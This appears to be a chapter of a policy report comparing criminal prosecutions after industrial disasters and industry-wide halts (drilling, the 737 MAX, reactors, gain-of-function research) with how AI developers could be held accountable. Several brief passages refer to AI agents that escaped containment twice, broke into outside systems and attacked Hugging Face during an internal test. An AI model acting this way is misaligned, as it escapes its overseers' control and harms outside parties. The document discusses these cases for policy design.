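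Prosecutors never charged them with killing or sickening anybody, as the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-peanut company exec gets 28 years in salmonella outbreak that killed 9* (2015) noted. The main charge against the brothers was fraud. Many customers required a certificate showing that each batch had tested negative for bacteria. The Eleventh Circuit's ruling upholding the convictions, *USA v. Michael Parnell, et al* (2018), describes how the company sent Kellogg's new batches with test results from old ones. Between January 2008 and January 2009, more than 60% of the batches of peanut paste for Kellogg's had no bacterial test at all. When a product tested positive for salmonella, the company retested it until it tested negative, and it shipped some products despite confirmed positive results. Stewart Parnell and Wilkerson then lied to federal inspectors about what they knew.

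Prosecutors therefore had to prove that the brothers knowingly deceived their customers, and the brothers' own emails made up most of the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *The 11th Circuit Upholds Longest Sentences Ever Imposed In Food Safety Prosecution*. In one, Stewart Parnell wrote "just ship it" and complained that he couldn't afford to lose another customer. Two former managers of the plant also testified that its certificates were false. The jury heard about the illnesses, but prosecutors agreed not to present evidence of the deaths. The scale of the harm counted at sentencing, when the judge held Stewart Parnell accountable for more than $100 million in losses and found that the brothers should have known they were risking people's lives. Food Safety News' *Six years of appeals ends with the Parnell brothers* (2025) reported that the brothers lost another appeal in August 2025 and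 were still in prison.

Don Blankenship, the chief executive of the coal company Massey Energy, also went to prison for what he did before a disaster. An explosion at Massey's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. Inspectors had found 549 safety violations there in 2009 alone. Many involved poor ventilation or a build-up of combustible material, both of which contributed to the explosion.

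In *United States of America v. Donald L. Blankenship*, the appeal judge Wynn (2017) recounted that Blankenship received daily reports of the violations, as well as warnings from a senior safety official. Blankenship told the manager in charge of the mine that it was "cheaper to break the safety laws and pay the fines", which is the calculation Becker described. Employees had told Blankenship that understaffing was a key cause of the violations, but Massey cut staff at the mine less than two months before the explosion.

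The jury convicted Blankenship of conspiring to wilfully violate mine safety standards. The trial judge had told jurors that reckless disregard counted as wilful, so prosecutors didn't have to prove that he intended each violation. He got one year in prison and a $250,000 fine, the maximum for the offence. The jury acquitted him of more serious charges, mainly about what he had told investors, that could have brought 30 years in prison, according to the Associated Press' *Ex-coal exec Blankenship sentenced to year in prison* (2016). He later challenged the conviction because prosecutors hadn't handed over documents before the trial, but the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Blankenship* (2021) left it in place.

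Parnell's sentence was 28 times as long as Blankenship's, although three times as many people died at Upper Big Branch as in the salmonella outbreak. The main reason is that Congress made wilful mine safety violations a misdemeanour, whereas a single count of wire fraud can bring 20 years in prison.

### A disputed forecast at Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan and cut the power to its cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. Public prosecutors decided not to charge anyone. According to *News Watch*, the newsletter of the anti-nuclear group CNIC, a citizens' review panel voted twice to overrule them. Court-appointed lawyers therefore took the case to trial, accusing three former executives of the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), of negligence that caused 44 deaths and 13 injuries. The dead were mostly elderly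 patients whose health failed during or after the evacuation, Newsday reported.

The executives had received a written warning. In 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the Fukushima plant, where the main buildings stood at 10 metres. The calculation relied on a 2002 government assessment that put the chance of a major tsunami earthquake along a long stretch of Japan's Pacific coast at about 20% over 30 years. That is roughly 0.7% a year for the whole stretch, and less for the part near Fukushima. TEPCO asked a society of civil engineers to study the assessment and planned to wait for its findings before building any defences.

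Three courts found the executives not guilty. The Supreme Court of Japan (2025) made two of the acquittals final in March 2025, after the third executive had died. The prosecution couldn't show that a sea wall or other defences would have been ready in time, so the only precaution left to consider was shutting down the plant. The courts reasoned that the law can require such a drastic step only if the danger is correspondingly easy to foresee. But the body that wrote the 2002 assessment had given parts of it a low reliability rating, and other public authorities hadn't fully adopted it. The prosecution therefore hadn't proved beyond reasonable doubt that the executives could foresee a tsunami that high as a realistic possibility.

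In 2022, a civil court had taken the opposite view of the same assessment. It found that the work had "considerable scientific reliability", according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022), and ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO ¥13.3 trillion (nearly $100 billion). The Tokyo High Court overturned the award in June 2025 because it too found that the executives couldn't have foreseen the disaster, the Taipei Times (2025) reported.

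Koichi Kusano, one of the Supreme Court judges, agreed with the acquittals but suggested that a different charge might have worked. TEPCO received the 15.7-metre estimate in spring 2008 and didn't report it to the government until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. Kusano thought the company had a duty to report it promptly, so that the government could have ordered TEPCO to protect the plant. Each reactor had to stop for inspection at least every 13 months and couldn't have restarted without the new defences, so all the threatened reactors might have been idle when the tsunami came. Kusano acknowledged that this depended on the government acting quickly.

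### The people closest to the accident

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010 and killed 11 workers. Hours before the explosion, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, the highest-ranking BP employees on board, had taken part in a pressure test to check that the well was sealed. The indictment alleged that they saw abnormal readings, accepted a nonsensical explanation for them, didn't phone the engineers on shore, and declared the test a success.

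Prosecutors charged Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine with two kinds of manslaughter. Seaman's manslaughter, under which a ship's captain can go to prison for negligence, was easier to prove. But *United States of America v. Robert Kaluza; Donald Vidrine* (Higginbotham, 2015) held that the statute didn't cover drilling supervisors. That left involuntary manslaughter, which required a "wanton or reckless disregard for life". Prosecutors dropped those charges in December 2015 because they no longer thought they could prove them.

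A task force of FBI agents and prosecutors had by then spent about two years on the disaster, according to the Associated Press' *Manslaughter Charges Dropped for BP Supervisors in Oil Spill* (2015). Vidrine pleaded guilty to a minor pollution offence, and a jury acquitted Kaluza of the same charge, as Lincoln Daily News' *Former BP rig supervisor found not guilty in oil spill case* reported. BP itself pleaded guilty to manslaughter and agreed to pay $4 billion in criminal penalties, but none of its employees was convicted of manslaughter. David Uhlmann, a former head of the Justice Department's environmental crimes section, thought the real responsibility lay with senior managers who had created a culture of risk-taking. It is very hard to prosecute anyone for a culture, because it can't be traced to one date or one person.

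Prosecutors also charged only one person at Boeing. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a flight-control system called MCAS was operating shortly before each crash. In *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*, the Justice Department accused Mark Forkner of learning about an important change to MCAS in 2016 and hiding it from the Federal Aviation Administration. Prosecutors said the concealment saved Boeing money by sparing airlines expensive pilot training.

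This was a fraud case, like Parnell's, but the jury acquitted Forkner in less than two hours. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had made critical changes without telling him and that the company and the regulator were using him as a scapegoat, according to AVweb's *Pilot Acquitted In MAX Case*. Forkner had told a colleague in a 2016 chat that he had lied to regulators "unknowingly", a word that helped the defence at least as much as the prosecution. One juror suggested the problem was more a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication", according to Godlewski's *Former Boeing Tech Pilot Found Not Guilty in 737 Max Case*.

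Boeing agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement in 2021. The Justice Department later dropped its criminal case against the company in return for $1.1 billion in fines and some remedial work. The judge who approved the dismissal wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", FlightGlobal reported, but thought he had no power to refuse it. The Fifth Circuit appeals court (2026) rejected the families' challenge in March and declined in May to rehear it.

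### Why two prosecutions succeeded

| Case | Deaths | Fault the prosecution had to prove | Evidence of a warning | Role of the accused | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peanut Corporation of America | 9 (estimate) | Intention to defraud | Positive salmonella tests | Company president who directed the scheme | 28 years in prison |
| Upper Big Branch mine | 29 | Wilfulness, including reckless disregard | Daily reports of violations | Chief executive who closely supervised the mine | 1 year in prison |
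| Fukushima | 44 | Negligence | A disputed tsunami forecast | Three senior executives | Acquitted |
| Deepwater Horizon | 11 | Recklessness, after the court threw out the negligence charges | Abnormal pressure readings | Two supervisors on the rig | Manslaughter charges dropped |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 346 | Intention to defraud | Alleged knowledge of a software change | Technical pilot | Acquitted |

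Conviction depended more on whether prosecutors could point to a definite rule the defendant had broken than on how much fault they had to prove. The Fukushima prosecution failed although it needed to prove only negligence, while the peanut prosecution succeeded although it had to prove deliberate fraud. Prosecutors could show that certificates were false or ventilation was missing without proving that anyone should have foreseen a disaster. The Fukushima and rig cases were entirely about what the defendants should have foreseen.

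A written warning seems to help prosecutors most when it describes something that has already gone wrong. The TEPCO executives could call a forecast speculative because experts disputed it, but Blankenship couldn't plausibly say the same about 549 recorded violations.

False records were decisive in the case against the Parnells, but prosecutors didn't need any against Blankenship. People who lie or destroy evidence don't always go to prison, either. A BP engineer who deleted text messages about the spill got six months of probation, and a manager at the contractor Halliburton got a year of probation for destroying evidence.

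Both convicted leaders were also close to the decisions. Parnell ran a fairly small company and told staff what to ship, while Blankenship ran a large one but personally decided whether to reopen a section of a mine. BP's and Boeing's top executives were much further from the pressure test and the software change, and none faced charges over the deaths.

### Offences written for leaders

Some legislatures have written crimes to deal with these problems. The one closest to a law on AI catastrophes is the UK's offence of making a decision that causes a bank to fail. Parliament passed it in 2013, after the financial crisis, and it took effect in 2016. A senior manager can get up to seven years in prison for making such a decision, or failing to prevent it, while aware that it might cause the bank to fail. Prosecutors must prove that the manager's conduct fell far below what anyone could reasonably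 expect and that the decision caused the failure.

No one is known to have been prosecuted under the law in the decade since. Few British banks have failed in that time, so prosecutors have had little chance to use it, and they would also struggle to win a case. Banks usually fail after years of bad lending by many people, often in a recession, and an accused manager could blame the recession or other people's loans. A similar law for AI would work only if investigators could trace a catastrophe to one decision.

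UK prosecutors once had to prove that a senior manager was guilty before a company could be convicted of manslaughter. The prosecution of P&O European Ferries failed under that rule after the 1987 Zeebrugge disaster, in which a ferry sailed with its bow doors open and 193 people died. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a jury can convict a company without finding a guilty manager if gross failures in the way it was run caused a death and senior management played a substantial part in them.

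The Act punishes only organisations, mainly through fines. The first company convicted, in 2011, was Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings, a small firm fined £385,000 after a pit collapsed and killed a young geologist. Most of the companies convicted since have also been small or medium-sized. The law was meant to make large companies easier to convict, but it is still easiest to use where the boss personally planned the work.

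The Australian state of Victoria went further in 2020 by making workplace manslaughter a crime for company officers as well as companies. The first conviction came in 2024 and again involved a small business, a stonemasonry company whose worker died when a forklift tipped over. A court initially fined the company A$1.3 million. Workplace manslaughter carries up to 25 years in prison, but the company's director, who had been driving the forklift, pleaded guilty to a lesser safety offence and avoided prison.

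US prosecutors have had more success with the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which Faegre Baker Daniels' *A Little Knowledge Goes a Long Way* (2017), a law-firm guide for the food industry, calls the Park doctrine. They use it rarely, but several prominent defendants have pleaded guilty:

- In 2007, three executives of Purdue Frederick, which sold the painkiller OxyContin, admitted misbranding it. They paid $34.5 million between them and avoided prison.
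- Four executives of the medical device maker Synthes got between five and nine months in 2011 over illegal trials of a bone cement. Three patients had died during surgery.
- Jack and Peter DeCoster, who ran the egg producer Quality Egg, got three months each in 2015 after a salmonella outbreak that made thousands of people ill.

Those guilty pleas suggest that executives find the charge hard to fight. But the sentences are short, and even so, the courts justified the DeCosters' prison terms partly by what the two men should have known. Only the Parnell brothers, who had deceived their customers, received very long sentences.

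### How a frontier developer compares

A frontier developer documents its own dangers much more than a peanut company does. It publishes safety frameworks and test results, and it keeps logs of what its models did. The nearest equivalent to a false salmonella certificate would be a report saying that a model passed a test that nobody ran. If an executive knew the report was false and customers paid for the model because of it, prosecutors might have a fraud case without explaining how the model caused a disaster. SB 53 already forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty is a civil fine.

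Fraud law wouldn't apply to an executive who was honest but reckless. A developer could accurately publish alarming test results and still release the model without deceiving anyone. Prosecutors would then need a rule against the release itself or a charge based on any deaths that resulted.

A charge based on deaths would probably be harder to prove against an AI executive than against a food executive. Health officials could match the salmonella in sick people to the strain in Peanut Corporation's products, but a virus built with a model's advice would contain nothing that identified the model. The attacker might also have used several models, or a downloaded one that left no records with its developer.

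Foreseeability would depend on the kind of warning. Suppose an outside evaluator tells a chief executive that a new model has a 1% chance of helping someone build a pathogen within a year, and other experts think the chance is negligible. Under the reasoning in the TEPCO case, this disputed forecast wouldn't oblige the executive to withdraw the model at a cost of billions of dollars, but it might oblige them to spend two weeks improving a filter. Prosecutors should therefore base the charge on the least burdensome precaution that would have worked. Prosecutors in the TEPCO case couldn't do this because they had no proof that any measure short of a shutdown would have been ready in time.

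The chief operating officer in the earlier example is in a position much closer to Blankenship's. Agents had already escaped twice, the fix required only a two-week delay, and the officer personally refused it in writing. Public remarks by AI leaders about a 10% or 25% risk of catastrophe would be weaker evidence, because they don't identify a particular fault that anyone could have repaired.

A useful law based on Kusano's idea could make it a crime for an executive to knowingly withhold a dangerous test result from the regulator beyond a fixed deadline. Prosecutors would need to prove only the result, the date and the executive's knowledge, and they could bring the case before anyone died. The law would also have to require the tests, or a company could avoid the duty to report by not running them. The regulator would need the power to act on the results. Japan's government could order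 TEPCO to protect its plant or stop using it, whereas SB 53 gives California no comparable power over an AI model.

### Whether the threat works without convictions

Supporters of these offences can reply that a law can succeed completely without producing any convictions. An executive who fears prosecution may ask for written reports, pay for more inspections and delay a risky launch, and so prevent the disaster that would have led to a prosecution.

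Prosecuting executives could plausibly make others more careful, but the evidence for this is weak. After Parnell's sentencing, a commentator in KQED's *Peanut exec gets 28 years in prison for deadly salmonella outbreak* said the case had put "a very big chill in the boardrooms of corporate America", but that is one person's impression. There is slightly better evidence from the UK, where the bank-failure offence came with wider rules that make each senior manager accept written responsibility for part of the business. When the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, reviewed those rules in 2020, most firms said the rules had improved behaviour. But companies have a reason to tell their regulator this, and managers may have been more worried about losing their careers than about a prison term that no court had imposed.

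The two convictions also show that record-keeping can fail to prevent harm. Blankenship received excellent information about Massey's violations every day. Peanut Corporation's customers demanded a certificate with each batch, so the company invented results. Unless someone outside the company checks the records and can stop the work, they probably don't save lives and are mostly useful to prosecutors afterwards.

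### What famous cases leave out

These five disasters are well known because many people died and the prosecutions made news. A search for famous trials misses cases that prosecutors quietly declined, small ones that ended in guilty pleas, and companies that fixed a fault in time. Five cases are also too few to separate the effects of a warning, a false record and a short chain of decisions, particularly when the strongest case had all three. The courts differed too, since judges decided the Fukushima case and juries decided most of the American ones.

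Deterred violations are the biggest gap in the evidence because they leave no trace. For example, the UK's bank-failure offence may have frightened some managers out of reckless decisions that would each have destroyed a bank. Or it may have frightened nobody, and the banks survived because regulators made them hold more capital after 2008. The public record would be the same in both cases, with few failed banks and no prosecutions.

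## What happened when whole industries were halted after an accident

After an accident, prosecutors deal with the people responsible, but regulators also have to decide what to do about similar companies that haven't had one. In each case below, governments stopped reactors, oil rigs, aircraft or laboratories that had caused no harm, because one of those might have the next accident.

| Halt | Trigger | Legal basis | What stopped | Length | Test for resuming |
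|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, US | Partial meltdown, March 1979 | Power to license reactors | New reactor licences | 11 months for low-power licences, 17 for full-power ones | New safety requirements for each plant |
| Gulf of Mexico, US | Oil rig explosion, April 2010 | Offshore leasing law | Drilling of new deepwater wells | Four and a half months, then slow permits | New safety rules, a chief executive's certificate and access to containment equipment |
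| Fukushima, Japan | Three meltdowns, March 2011 | No general order; reactors closed for routine inspection and couldn't restart | Every reactor in the country | Years; many never restarted | Standards issued in 2013, plus local consent |
| Boeing 737 MAX, worldwide | Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 | Each country's control of its airspace | One aircraft model | 20 months in the US, nearly four years in China | New software and pilot training |
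| Gain-of-function research, US | Laboratory lapses in 2014 | Control of federal grants | Funding for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | 38 months | Expert review of risky projects |

### A court blocks the first drilling moratorium

After the Deepwater Horizon exploded, President Obama gave the Interior Department 30 days to recommend safety measures. On 28 May 2010, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered companies to stop drilling deepwater wells for six months. The order covered all new permits and 33 wells that companies were already drilling. Wells already producing oil could continue.

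Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplied ships to the rigs, sued along with about 40 other companies. On 22 June the federal judge Martin Feldman granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a court can make before trial if the challenger is likely to win. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al* (2010), he acknowledged that the law let the government suspend drilling that threatened serious harm. But he found that Salazar hadn't explained why every deepwater rig posed such a threat:

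- Officials had studied the Deepwater Horizon but not the 33 other rigs, most of which had passed an inspection since the explosion.
- Their report discussed the dangers of drilling below 1,000 feet of water, but the moratorium started at 500 feet.
- Salazar gave no sign of having considered suspending individual rigs until they met the new safety rules.
- Nobody had worked out how long the new safety measures would take, so the choice of six months had no clear basis.

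The government had better evidence for halting drilling than Feldman implied when he asked, "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" Blowout preventers, the stacks of valves that seal a runaway well, include blades called shear rams that are supposed to cut through the drill pipe as a last resort. In one study, the rams failed on three of the six rigs tested. Feldman couldn't see what this had to do with a depth of 500 feet. But that many failures would have justified testing every rig at once, though not necessarily keeping them all idle for six months.

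The government also damaged its credibility. Its report claimed that seven outside experts had reviewed the recommendations, but the draft they saw proposed halting only exploratory wells in more than 1,000 feet of water. Five of the experts publicly rejected the blanket moratorium. Salazar apologised, and an inspector general found that nobody had asked the experts to review the moratorium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Interior Department report on oil drilling moratorium misleading* (2010).

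Some lawyers thought Feldman had been far too strict. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Judge's Injunction Blocking Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling Discounts Statutory Intent* (2010) argued that he had ignored the emergency and Congress's wish to let officials suspend dangerous drilling. Oil was still pouring into the Gulf when he ruled, but an emergency is a better excuse for thin reasoning in an order that lasts a week or two than in one that lasts six months.

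### The government tries again

Feldman's ruling didn't restart drilling. Salazar announced the same day that he would issue another order, and companies had little reason to resume work they would soon have to stop. On 8 July an appeals court refused to suspend the injunction because the government hadn't shown that anyone was about to drill. Four days later Salazar withdrew the first moratorium and issued a second.

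The new suspension was the same "in scope and substance", the appeal judge Southwick (2013) wrote in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*, but it came with much fuller reasons. The Department of the Interior's *Decision memorandum regarding the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities* (2010) replaced the 500-foot depth limit with a definition based on the type of blowout preventer and whether the rig floated. In it, Salazar argued that the government needed time to learn what had caused the explosion, that the industry had no reliable way to stop a deepwater blowout, and that BP's spill was using up the available cleanup equipment.

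This time he had evidence about the rest of the industry. Only a few manufacturers made blowout preventers, mostly from standard parts, and new tests had found unexpected faults in the ones on BP's relief wells. A House subcommittee had concluded that five major oil companies were no better prepared for a large spill than BP. In March BP had claimed it could remove 491,721 barrels of oil a day from the water, but by July its skimmers were averaging fewer than 900. Inspectors had found no violations on 27 of 29 other rigs, but this was little reassurance because the Deepwater Horizon had also passed its latest inspections.

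Salazar considered letting lower-risk rigs leave the moratorium early if they met published criteria. He rejected the idea because officials didn't yet know what the criteria should be. His reason was honest, but the decision left careful companies with no way to qualify for an early exit.

He lifted the moratorium on 12 October, seven weeks early. Under the Department of the Interior's *Termination of the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities*, each company had to show that it had binding arrangements for equipment to contain a blowout. Its chief executive also had to certify that the company had complied with all the rules, including new ones on well design and blowout preventers. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime, so chief executives could be prosecuted for certifications they knew were false. Permits then came slowly. The first for a new deepwater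 well of the kind the moratorium had covered wasn't issued until the end of February 2011, so for many companies the halt in effect lasted about nine months.

Feldman later held the department in contempt and awarded the companies about $530,000 in legal costs. The appeals court reversed the ruling because his injunction hadn't forbidden a new moratorium. Legal Planet's *Fifth Circuit reverses Gulf of Mexico moratorium contempt ruling* (2012) called the contempt finding "beyond the pale".

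### What the ruling implies for companies that had no accident

The case is a weak precedent because no court ruled on whether the second moratorium was lawful or whether the offshore drilling law allowed a six-month halt to all deepwater drilling. It is more useful as a guide to what judges will ask. Before halting a company that has had no accident, a government should be able to show that the company probably has the same fault as the one that had the accident.

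An order in late July 2026 to halt every AI developer would have had the same weakness as Salazar's first moratorium, because officials would have relied mainly on what happened at OpenAI. The evidence for a wider halt would have grown as other developers disclosed that their own agents had broken into outside systems, much as the faulty blowout preventers strengthened Salazar's second order.

After the Fukushima accident, German authorities ordered the country's oldest reactors to close for three months. Courts ruled the order against the Biblis plant unlawful, partly because officials hadn't given its owner a hearing.

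The oil companies had a weaker claim to keep operating than AI developers would in one respect, because they were drilling on federal property. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling called such drilling "a privilege to be earned, not a private right". AI developers mostly use private data centres, so a government would need a statute that clearly let it stop them.

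Winning in court also did little to help the drilling companies. An AI developer that overturned a 30-day halt on day 20 could face a new order on day 21. A fair law would let officials replace a blocked order only if they had new evidence or a judge approved it first. It could also make the company that had the accident compensate people who lost work through no fault of their own. BP set up a $100 million fund for idle rig workers in 2010.

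### What the moratorium cost

*Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010), a report by several federal agencies, estimated that drilling companies would spend $1.8 billion less over six months and that the Gulf Coast would temporarily lose at most 8,000 to 12,000 jobs. Almost all the rigs stayed in the Gulf, and many companies kept their crews. The agencies counted lost production as a delay because the oil would still be there later.

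Van Ryan (2010), in *New Study* on the oil industry's main lobbying website, publicised an economist's much higher estimate of 19,536 jobs and $5 billion in economic activity lost. Knowledge Problem's *Estimating job losses due to the deepwater drilling moratorium* pointed out that the agencies had first arrived at nearly 20,000 jobs. They then assumed that the true effect was only 40% to 60% as large, which explains most of the gap in jobs. They had some reason for this, since earlier studies had wrongly assumed that companies would dismiss all their rig workers. By mid-September, only 820 people in three states had blamed the moratorium in their unemployment claims, although self-employed workers couldn't claim.

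IADC's *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue* reports that Louisiana politicians objected that the government had studied the moratorium's cost only after imposing it. A more basic flaw was that Salazar's memo compared the cost of the moratorium with the full cost of another spill, without allowing for the likelihood that no spill would happen.

A rough calculation makes the decision look much closer than he suggested. Deepwater drilling began in earnest in the late 1990s, so there had been one disaster in about 12 years. That rate implies about a 4% chance of another in any six months. If a second spill would have cost $40 billion, the moratorium prevented an expected loss of about $1.7 billion, almost the same as the fall in spending. One disaster is a poor basis for estimating a rate, and companies would have made up some of the spending later. But a second spill would have been unusually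 bad while the cleanup ships were busy with BP's, so the halt was probably worth its cost.

### Foreign regulators ground the 737 MAX

A second Boeing 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019. China grounded the model the next day, and Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March. That evening the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the plane, still said it had no basis for grounding it. Canada grounded it on the morning of 13 March, and the US did the same a few hours later, citing new satellite data that suggested the two crashes were similar.

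The FAA had good reason to act sooner. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it, but the agency let airlines keep flying the plane while Boeing worked on new software.

Foreign regulators had leverage because each controls its own airspace, and an airliner that can't land abroad is worth much less. They also decided for themselves when the 737 MAX was safe to fly again. The FAA cleared it in November 2020. The EU followed in January 2021 after adding its own conditions, and Chinese airlines didn't carry passengers on it again until January 2023. China was in a trade dispute with the US for much of that time, so safety may not have been its only reason for waiting. By most estimates, the grounding cost Boeing around $20 billion.

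After the 2010 ruling, the environmental lawyer David Guest answered Feldman's question about airplanes in Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*. He argued that if a 747 crashed, the government could reasonably ground the fleet until it knew the cause. Regulators did much the same in 2019, but they grounded only the model with the suspect flight-control system, while other Boeing and Airbus aircraft kept flying.

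The FAA acted even more precisely in January 2024, after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. It grounded the 171 jets with the same kind of panel and let each one return once it passed inspection. The first jets returned to passenger service within three weeks. By then, airlines had found loose bolts on other planes, so the inspections were worthwhile.

### Halting new reactors or all of them

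After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stopped licensing new reactors but let most existing ones keep running. The main exceptions were other reactors made by Babcock & Wilcox, the manufacturer of the damaged one, which their owners shut down for modifications. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island stayed shut longest, until 1985. According to *Incident Chronology at TMI from NRC*, compiled by the local campaign group TMIA, the NRC ordered in July 1979 that it stay shut until there were assurances that it could run safely.

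After the accident, Japan's reactors shut one at a time for their regular inspections, and the national and local governments wouldn't let them restart. By May 2012 none was running, although Japan had never ordered them all to close. A new regulator didn't issue its safety standards until July 2013, so for more than two years owners had no settled requirements to meet. Fewer than half of the 54 reactors that Japan had before the accident have restarted.

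The European Union reviewed its reactors without halting them. In "stress tests" during 2011 and 2012, operators assessed how their plants would cope with extreme earthquakes, floods and power cuts, and teams from other countries checked the results. The reviewers found that about 120 of some 145 reactors needed new or better earthquake sensors. The European Commission estimated that all the improvements would cost €10 billion to €25 billion. It concluded that no reactor had to close on technical grounds, but it had no power to close one.

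### Deaths from the replacement for nuclear power

Japan burned imported gas, oil and coal to replace the power from its reactors, and electricity prices rose. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi found that people used less energy in response, which increased deaths in very cold weather. The evacuation around Fukushima caused an estimated 1,232 deaths, and radiation was projected to eventually cause 130 more. Neidell and colleagues calculated that higher prices probably killed more people nationwide within four years than the evacuation and radiation combined.

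World fuel prices and a falling yen also affected Japanese electricity bills, so the effect of the shutdowns is hard to isolate. The benefit of the shutdowns was a lower chance of another accident, which nobody has measured well. They shouldn't be judged against the death toll of the first accident, because they came too late to prevent it. Still, thousands of deaths are a very serious harm for a precaution to cause, and Japan could have avoided many of them by setting its standards sooner and subsidising heating.

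Likewise, switching off frontier AI models that hospitals and power companies rely on could kill people, whereas pausing the training of new models would do far less immediate harm. The US approach after Three Mile Island is therefore a better starting point than Japan's, unless the models already in use are the danger.

A halt can also deter customers and investors long after it ends. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the oil spill commission's 2011 report, said the reaction to Three Mile Island kept the US nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades. There were probably other causes, since orders for new reactors had collapsed several years before the accident. But if the accident contributed even modestly, the lost reactors mattered far more than the 17-month pause in licensing.

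### A research pause that controlled only money

In 2014 US government laboratories accidentally exposed staff to anthrax, contaminated a mild flu sample with a deadly strain and found forgotten vials of smallpox. That October the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments that could be expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. None of the three accidents involved such an experiment. Officials reasoned that a similar lapse with an enhanced virus could start a pandemic.

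The pause initially affected 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health later exempted ten, including several on MERS. The pause was evidently too broad. An advisory board concluded in 2016 that only a small share of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government set up a panel to review the riskiest proposals. It reviewed only three projects in its first few years.

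The White House could only ask researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. An American laboratory with a private donor could still do the same experiments, as could a laboratory in Europe or China funded by its own government. Nobody counted these experiments, so it is impossible to know whether the pause reduced dangerous research or just moved some of it. The rules that replaced the pause kept the same loophole. In 2022, Boston University researchers combined parts of two coronavirus strains, and the university argued that it hadn't needed federal clearance because federal money hadn't directly paid for the experiment.

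This would put even less pressure on frontier developers, because most of their money comes from investors and customers. For them, the nearest equivalent to a grant is access to large numbers of advanced chips, which every frontier developer needs.

### What an inquiry into one company would have missed

Investigators of Three Mile Island found that the accident had almost happened before. In 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and operators made the same mistake of cutting back the emergency cooling water. That reactor was running at low power, so they had time to recover. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox urged the company to warn its other customers, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. The review also extended to the regulator, and the plan that followed originally included 17 actions for the NRC's own commissioners, according to the NRC's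 *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues*.

The oil spill commission found faults well beyond BP. It counted 79 accidents in the Gulf between 1996 and 2009 in which companies lost control of a well. Offshore workers in U.S. waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, although many of the same companies operated in both places. No federal rule covered the pressure test that BP's supervisors misread, and there were no meaningful rules on cementing a well. The government had taken many of its safety standards from the industry's own lobby group, and one industry representative told the commission that these had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". AI laws that let developers write their own safety frameworks risk similarly weak standards.

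None of this required a halt. The commission reported in January 2011, three months after the moratorium ended, when investigators were still examining the failed blowout preventer. The halt mainly gave the government time to write rules and companies time to prepare for another blowout. Major oil companies committed $1 billion to a shared system for containing one.

The Boeing inquiries found that the FAA had left too much of the safety review to Boeing's own employees and hadn't fully understood the flight-control system it was approving. In 2011, the oil spill commission had praised this arrangement as a good example of government and industry sharing experts, which shows that even a careful review of one industry can recommend a practice that later fails in another.

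### Whether the changes lasted

Reforms lasted longest where someone had a continuing reason to maintain them. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies created an institute that inspects their plants and compares their performance. It still exists, largely because every owner knows that an accident at one plant could close the others. The US Navy set up a strict certification system within 54 days of losing the submarine Thresher in 1963 and hasn't lost a certified submarine since.

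Government reforms have been easier to undo. After the Gulf spill, the Interior Department separated the office that leases the seabed from the one that enforces safety, so that pursuing oil revenue wouldn't weaken inspections. It merged them again in July 2026 (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The administration also proposed cutting their combined staff by 20%, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, from Rep. Huffman's office. Japan limited reactors to 40 years, with one possible 20-year extension, but a 2023 law lets owners exclude time spent shut down from that limit. The rules on gain-of-function research changed again in May 2025, when President Trump ordered a new pause on federal funding for dangerous work and asked officials to propose controls on research that the government doesn't fund.

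### Software that can be copied and rivals that keep working

Anyone can see whether a jet is parked or a rig has stopped drilling, but an AI developer could announce a halt and keep using the model inside the company, where only an inspector, a whistleblower or a record of chip use would reveal it. If someone has stolen or published the model's weights, the developer can't stop others from using it. In this respect AI is more like virus research than aviation, since one person can carry the essential material or knowledge across a border.

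Foreign regulators could still put pressure on a developer as they did on Boeing. The EU can restrict a model's access to its market, which would cost a large developer a lot of revenue. But Boeing's planes were dangerous only when airlines flew them, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an internal test that the company could have run without any European customers.

Competition would also hurt a halted AI developer faster than it hurt drilling companies or Boeing. Rigs are expensive to move and the oil stays where it is, so drilling companies could wait out the moratorium. Airlines that wanted to replace the 737 MAX with an Airbus faced a queue of several years. Many of an AI company's customers can switch to a rival, including a Chinese one, in an afternoon. The 20-month grounding hurt Boeing, but during a halt that long, a frontier AI developer's rivals would release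 several generations of models.

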